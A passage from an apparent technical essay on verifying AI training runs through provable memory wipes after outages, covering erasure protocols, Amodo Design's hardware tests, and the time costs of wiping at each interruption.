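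Some investigations would still end without an answer. Lablup never found the cause of four of its 21 failures, even though it had full access to its own cluster and no reason to deceive itself. If the procedure allowed only a finding of error or malice, the verifier would have to guess in such cases.

An agreed allowance for unexplained outages would be more realistic. Cankaya proposes something similar for faults in the audit equipment, which a dishonest verifier could trigger on purpose to leak the operator's secrets one bit at a time. The two sides would agree on a normal fault rate and investigate anything above it. The allowance for unexplained outages could work the same way, with the limit set in GPU-hours so that a long outage on a thousand machines counts for more than a brief one on a single machine.

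## Erasing memory before a run resumes: Amodo Design's tests

An unexplained outage matters less if nothing the machines computed during it survives. A restart gives the verifier a chance to ensure this. Before the run resumes, the operator would erase everything stored on the machines, prove that it has done so, and load only approved software and the committed checkpoint. A hidden job that ran during the outage would lose its progress and have to start over in the next outage.

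Wiping memory before every resumption could greatly reduce how far a hidden run gets. In the Llama 3 estimate, a hidden run could reach about 3 × 10^24 operations, but only if it picked up in each of the 419 unexpected interruptions where it had stopped in the last. With the wipes, it could get no further than one 19-minute interruption allows, which is about 7.5 × 10^21 operations, or 0.02% of the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

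The wipe has to be the last step before the checkpoint loads. If the operator wiped the machines early in the outage and then ran a hidden job, the job's state could stay in main memory through the next stretch of training. The method also needs network taps or something similar at the cluster's boundary, so that the operator can't copy the state elsewhere before the wipe. Even then, it would not stop a small experiment that finishes within one outage, because the result might be a single number that a technician can write down.

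### Questions that only a full memory can answer

A proof of secure erasure lets a verifier check that a machine has erased its memory without relying on the machine's own report, which could be false because the operator controls the machine. The machine must fill its memory with data that the verifier determines, leaving no room for anything else, and then answer questions about that data.

Researchers developed the method to clear malware from cheap connected devices that have no security hardware. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, trace it to a 2010 protocol in which the verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold. Later versions send only a short seed and let the device compute the rest. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, designed one that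 works roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random seed, which selects a hash function H.
2. The machine computes a long series of values. The value at position n is L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ)), where ‖ again joins items and p₁ to pₖ are other positions that a fixed pattern links to n. Nobody can compute a value without first computing the ones it depends on.
3. The machine keeps only values that take a lot of hashing to recreate, until they fill its memory. It overwrites the others as it goes.
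4. The verifier asks for the values at random locations, with a time limit for each answer.
5. The verifier computes the same values and compares them. It has to rebuild only the parts of the pattern it asked about.

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* (2026) applies this protocol to AI servers. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that works on ways to verify AI computing.

An operator could try to keep a hidden file in part of the memory and recompute the missing values when the verifier asks for them. Let q be the number of hashes the machine can compute within the time limit, and γ the fewest it needs to recreate a missing value. The cheat fails if q < γ. Amodo measured 40.9 million hashes a second on a server processor and assumed that a question and its answer take one millisecond, so q is 40,900. The pattern requires γ to be a power of two, and Amodo chose 65,536, the smallest one above q.

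An operator with a processor 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's could hide data and still pass. A shorter time limit would help. Amodo calls one millisecond a safe overestimate, because reading from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast data-center switches add only microseconds. With a limit of 0.1 milliseconds, Amodo's processor could compute only 4,090 hashes.

A machine that hides data in 6% of its memory still answers 94% of the questions correctly, so the verifier has to ask many. Bursuc and colleagues calculate that 112 questions cut the machine's chance of passing to one in a thousand. Smaller files take far more questions to detect. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses the example of a 1 GB model hidden in a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, which is 0.005% of the total. By the same formula, the verifier would need about 133,000 questions,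 which would take a little over two minutes at a millisecond each.

### Why everything must be full at once

If the verifier wiped disks or machines one at a time, the operator could move the hidden data between them. All of the storage therefore has to be full at the same time and stay full until the questions end.

The time limit doesn't stop a server from getting help from another machine in the same cluster. Bursuc and colleagues assume that any outside helper is too far away to answer in time, which is reasonable for a computer in another city. But by Cankaya's figures, a server can fetch data from a neighbour's memory in one or two microseconds, so a one-millisecond limit leaves time for hundreds of fetches. An answer within the limit therefore shows that some machine stored the value, but not which one.

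A much tighter time limit might distinguish one server's memory from another's, because reading local memory takes only 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can do this. Until someone shows that it can, the verifier has to disconnect the machines it wipes or wipe everything they connect to.

For a training run, that means the whole cluster. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo lists wiping them as future work.

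### From a Raspberry Pi to an AI server

Amodo first tried the protocol on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The protocol erased more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of main memory and all of an attached solid-state disk.

Most of the trouble came from the operating system, which normally decides which program gets which part of memory and moves data to disk when space runs short. Amodo had to build the wiping program into the core of a stripped-down version of Linux, and mistakes crashed the machine. A training cluster would need to boot into such a wiping system and then boot again into its normal software, so a verifier that relies on boot counters should expect at least two boots for each wipe.

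Amodo then moved to a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs and a 32-core processor, where hashing took the most time. Filling 130 GiB as a single block requires storing 4.4 billion values, but the machine has to compute 9.1 trillion to get them because it discards any that would be easy to recreate. At the measured speed, this would take about 61 hours.

Splitting the memory into chunks made erasure much faster. Each chunk has its own pattern with 65,536 stored values, which by Amodo's scaling rule needs only about a quarter as much hashing per stored value. The machine can also fill many chunks in parallel. Scaling up these results, Amodo estimated that erasing a compute tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes. The estimate covers only volatile memory, which loses its contents without power.

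Amodo has corrected these results. The first version of the post left out part of the rule that only hard-to-recreate values count, which affected the calculated wipe times. The 43-minute figure comes from the corrected analysis.

Disks are far slower. Amodo tested a 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB a second. It kept up that speed for about 12 GiB, then slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB a second, and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might shorten this. With the 15 TB split across four equal drives, it would take about six hours.

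| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing speed on the server processor | 40.9 million a second | Measured |
| Main memory erased on the Raspberry Pi | Over 1,900 MB of 2 GB | Measured |
| Filling a 1 TB disk | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Time for a question and its answer | 1 millisecond | Assumed |
| Wiping the volatile memory of a GB200 tray | 43 minutes | Scaled up from the H200 server |
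| Wiping a GB200 system with 15 TB of disks | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from one disk |

These tests measured how fast a machine can fill its memory, and nobody tried to cheat during them. Amodo had not yet published a time for the questions.

The importance of disk speed is consistent with tests on small devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers with at most 440 KB of memory, and found that connection speed mattered more than the theory had suggested. The slower protocols took several seconds, and none was best in every setting.

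Nobody seems to have published newer measurements for AI servers. Cankaya estimates that erasing the volatile memory of a group of a few hundred chips takes tens of minutes and erasing disks takes hours, but the working paper refers to Amodo's tests, so these estimates are not independent support. The working paper also mentions a forthcoming paper on a similar method that fills main memory, GPU memory and caches. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists memory wipes among the firm's current projects.

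### The last gigabyte

The wipe can't cover all memory, because the wiping program, the drivers and the keys have to take up some of it. Amodo expects to get the unwiped part below 1 GiB with a minimal Linux system, but still has to find out how much space the GPU drivers need.

Leaving 1 GiB unerased may be too much. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a wipe must cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory to rule out a small hidden model, and rates the method "maybe impractical". For the rack in its example, the wipe could miss at most about 1.9 GB. If Amodo's 1 GiB applies to each machine, two machines would exceed that limit.

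Small amounts of unwiped memory also add up across a cluster. Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs would fill 2,048 eight-GPU machines, and 1 GiB on each would total 2,048 GiB, more than the 1,863 GiB Olmo-core checkpoint. A cheater couldn't use all of this space, since the wiping software occupies much of it. The verifier could also limit the problem by attesting that software, which would be the same on every machine. But the check would then depend again on the chip's security hardware, which the wipe was supposed to make unnecessary.

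Disks may hold more than they appear to, and Cankaya leaves open what an operator could do with flash memory that a wipe can't reach.

### What wiping would cost a training run

Llama 3's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Wiping the whole cluster's volatile memory at each one would have taken about 300 hours, or 23% of the run, if each wipe took 43 minutes, as on a GB200 tray. The run's actual unproductive time was at most about 130 hours. Wiping the disks as well, at 24 hours each time, would have taken about 10,000 hours, nearly eight times the length of the run.

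The wipe would also destroy the copies of the training state that fast recovery systems such as PHOENIX keep in memory. Every restart would then go back to the last saved checkpoint, so the run would have to save checkpoints more often to avoid repeating a lot of work.

The table compares some cheaper arrangements. All of them leave out the disks.

| Arrangement | Time added to the 54-day run | What could survive |
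|---|---|---|
| Wipe the whole cluster at every interruption | 300 hours (23%) | Hidden work from one interruption at most |
| Wipe the whole cluster at one interruption in ten | 30 hours (2.3%) | Hidden work from about ten interruptions |
| Wipe only the machines that leave or join the run | Almost none | Anything on the other machines |

Wiping memory at one in ten interruptions seems a good tradeoff. Hidden work from ten interruptions would total about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2% of the training of Llama 3.1 405B. If the verifier chose the interruptions at random, the longest stretch without a wipe would probably be about 40 interruptions, and the hidden work could reach 0.8%.

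A wipe deletes a cheater's progress but, unlike a random audit, doesn't detect the cheating. Wiping at every tenth interruption would therefore limit that progress more firmly than wiping at random. But with a fixed schedule, the operator would know when to move the hidden state out of the way. Random wipes are better if the cluster's boundary is leaky, provided the verifier announces each one only after cutting the outside links.

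Amodo also plans to look into partial wipes, which cover only part of each system. Wiping a random tenth of the machines at each interruption instead wouldn't save any time, because machines wipe in parallel and the rest would have to wait for them. The hidden state could also move to a machine outside the sample.

Wiping only replaced machines would use little compute because the run doesn't have to wait. At one machine per interruption, it would take about 2,400 GPU-hours out of 21 million. It would erase the copy of the model left in the memory of a machine that is removed, and ensure that a spare brings no data into the run. The operator would have to disconnect each machine during the wipe so that neighbouring machines couldn't assist it.

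A spare's GPU memory could also stay filled with the verifier's values until the run needs the spare. The GPUs would then have no room to train a model, and the verifier could check this by periodically asking for a few of the values. This would help with the idle spares that compute accounting can't explain. If the operator filled only the GPU memory, the spare could keep its normal operating system running and still join the run quickly.

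#### Keeping the disks elsewhere

The simplest way to deal with slow disks is to keep disks out of the racks. Commenters on AI verification proposals have suggested keeping all permanent storage outside the unit that gets wiped, then reloading approved files over a fast connection. The verifier would have to monitor that connection closely, because the operator could otherwise save a hidden job's state on the outside disks and reload it after the wipe. Amodo treats the design of such a data center as an open question.

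If there are no disks to fill, the verifier might be able to send the random data faster than the machine could compute it. Amodo rejected sending the data because its figure for a whole rack was 500 TB, which would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. But the GPU memory in the 100-GPU rack described earlier is only 19.2 TB, which would take about six and a half minutes. Over 419 interruptions, that adds up to 45 hours, or 3.4% of the run. Filling main memory would take more time, and the verifier would need equipment that could supply every rack at once.

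Commenters have also suggested cutting the power to a rack, since volatile memory loses its contents when the power is off. This could take minutes and needs no hashing. The verifier would have to control the power supply and keep it off long enough, because data can linger briefly in memory chips. Nobody seems to have tested this on an AI rack as a way to prove that memory was erased.

The largest runs need one of these faster methods. With a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, a 43-minute wipe of the whole cluster would rarely finish before the next failure. Wiping only the affected replica would lengthen its repair from 10 minutes to 53. An average of about three of the dozen replicas would then be out of the run, compared with about half a replica now.
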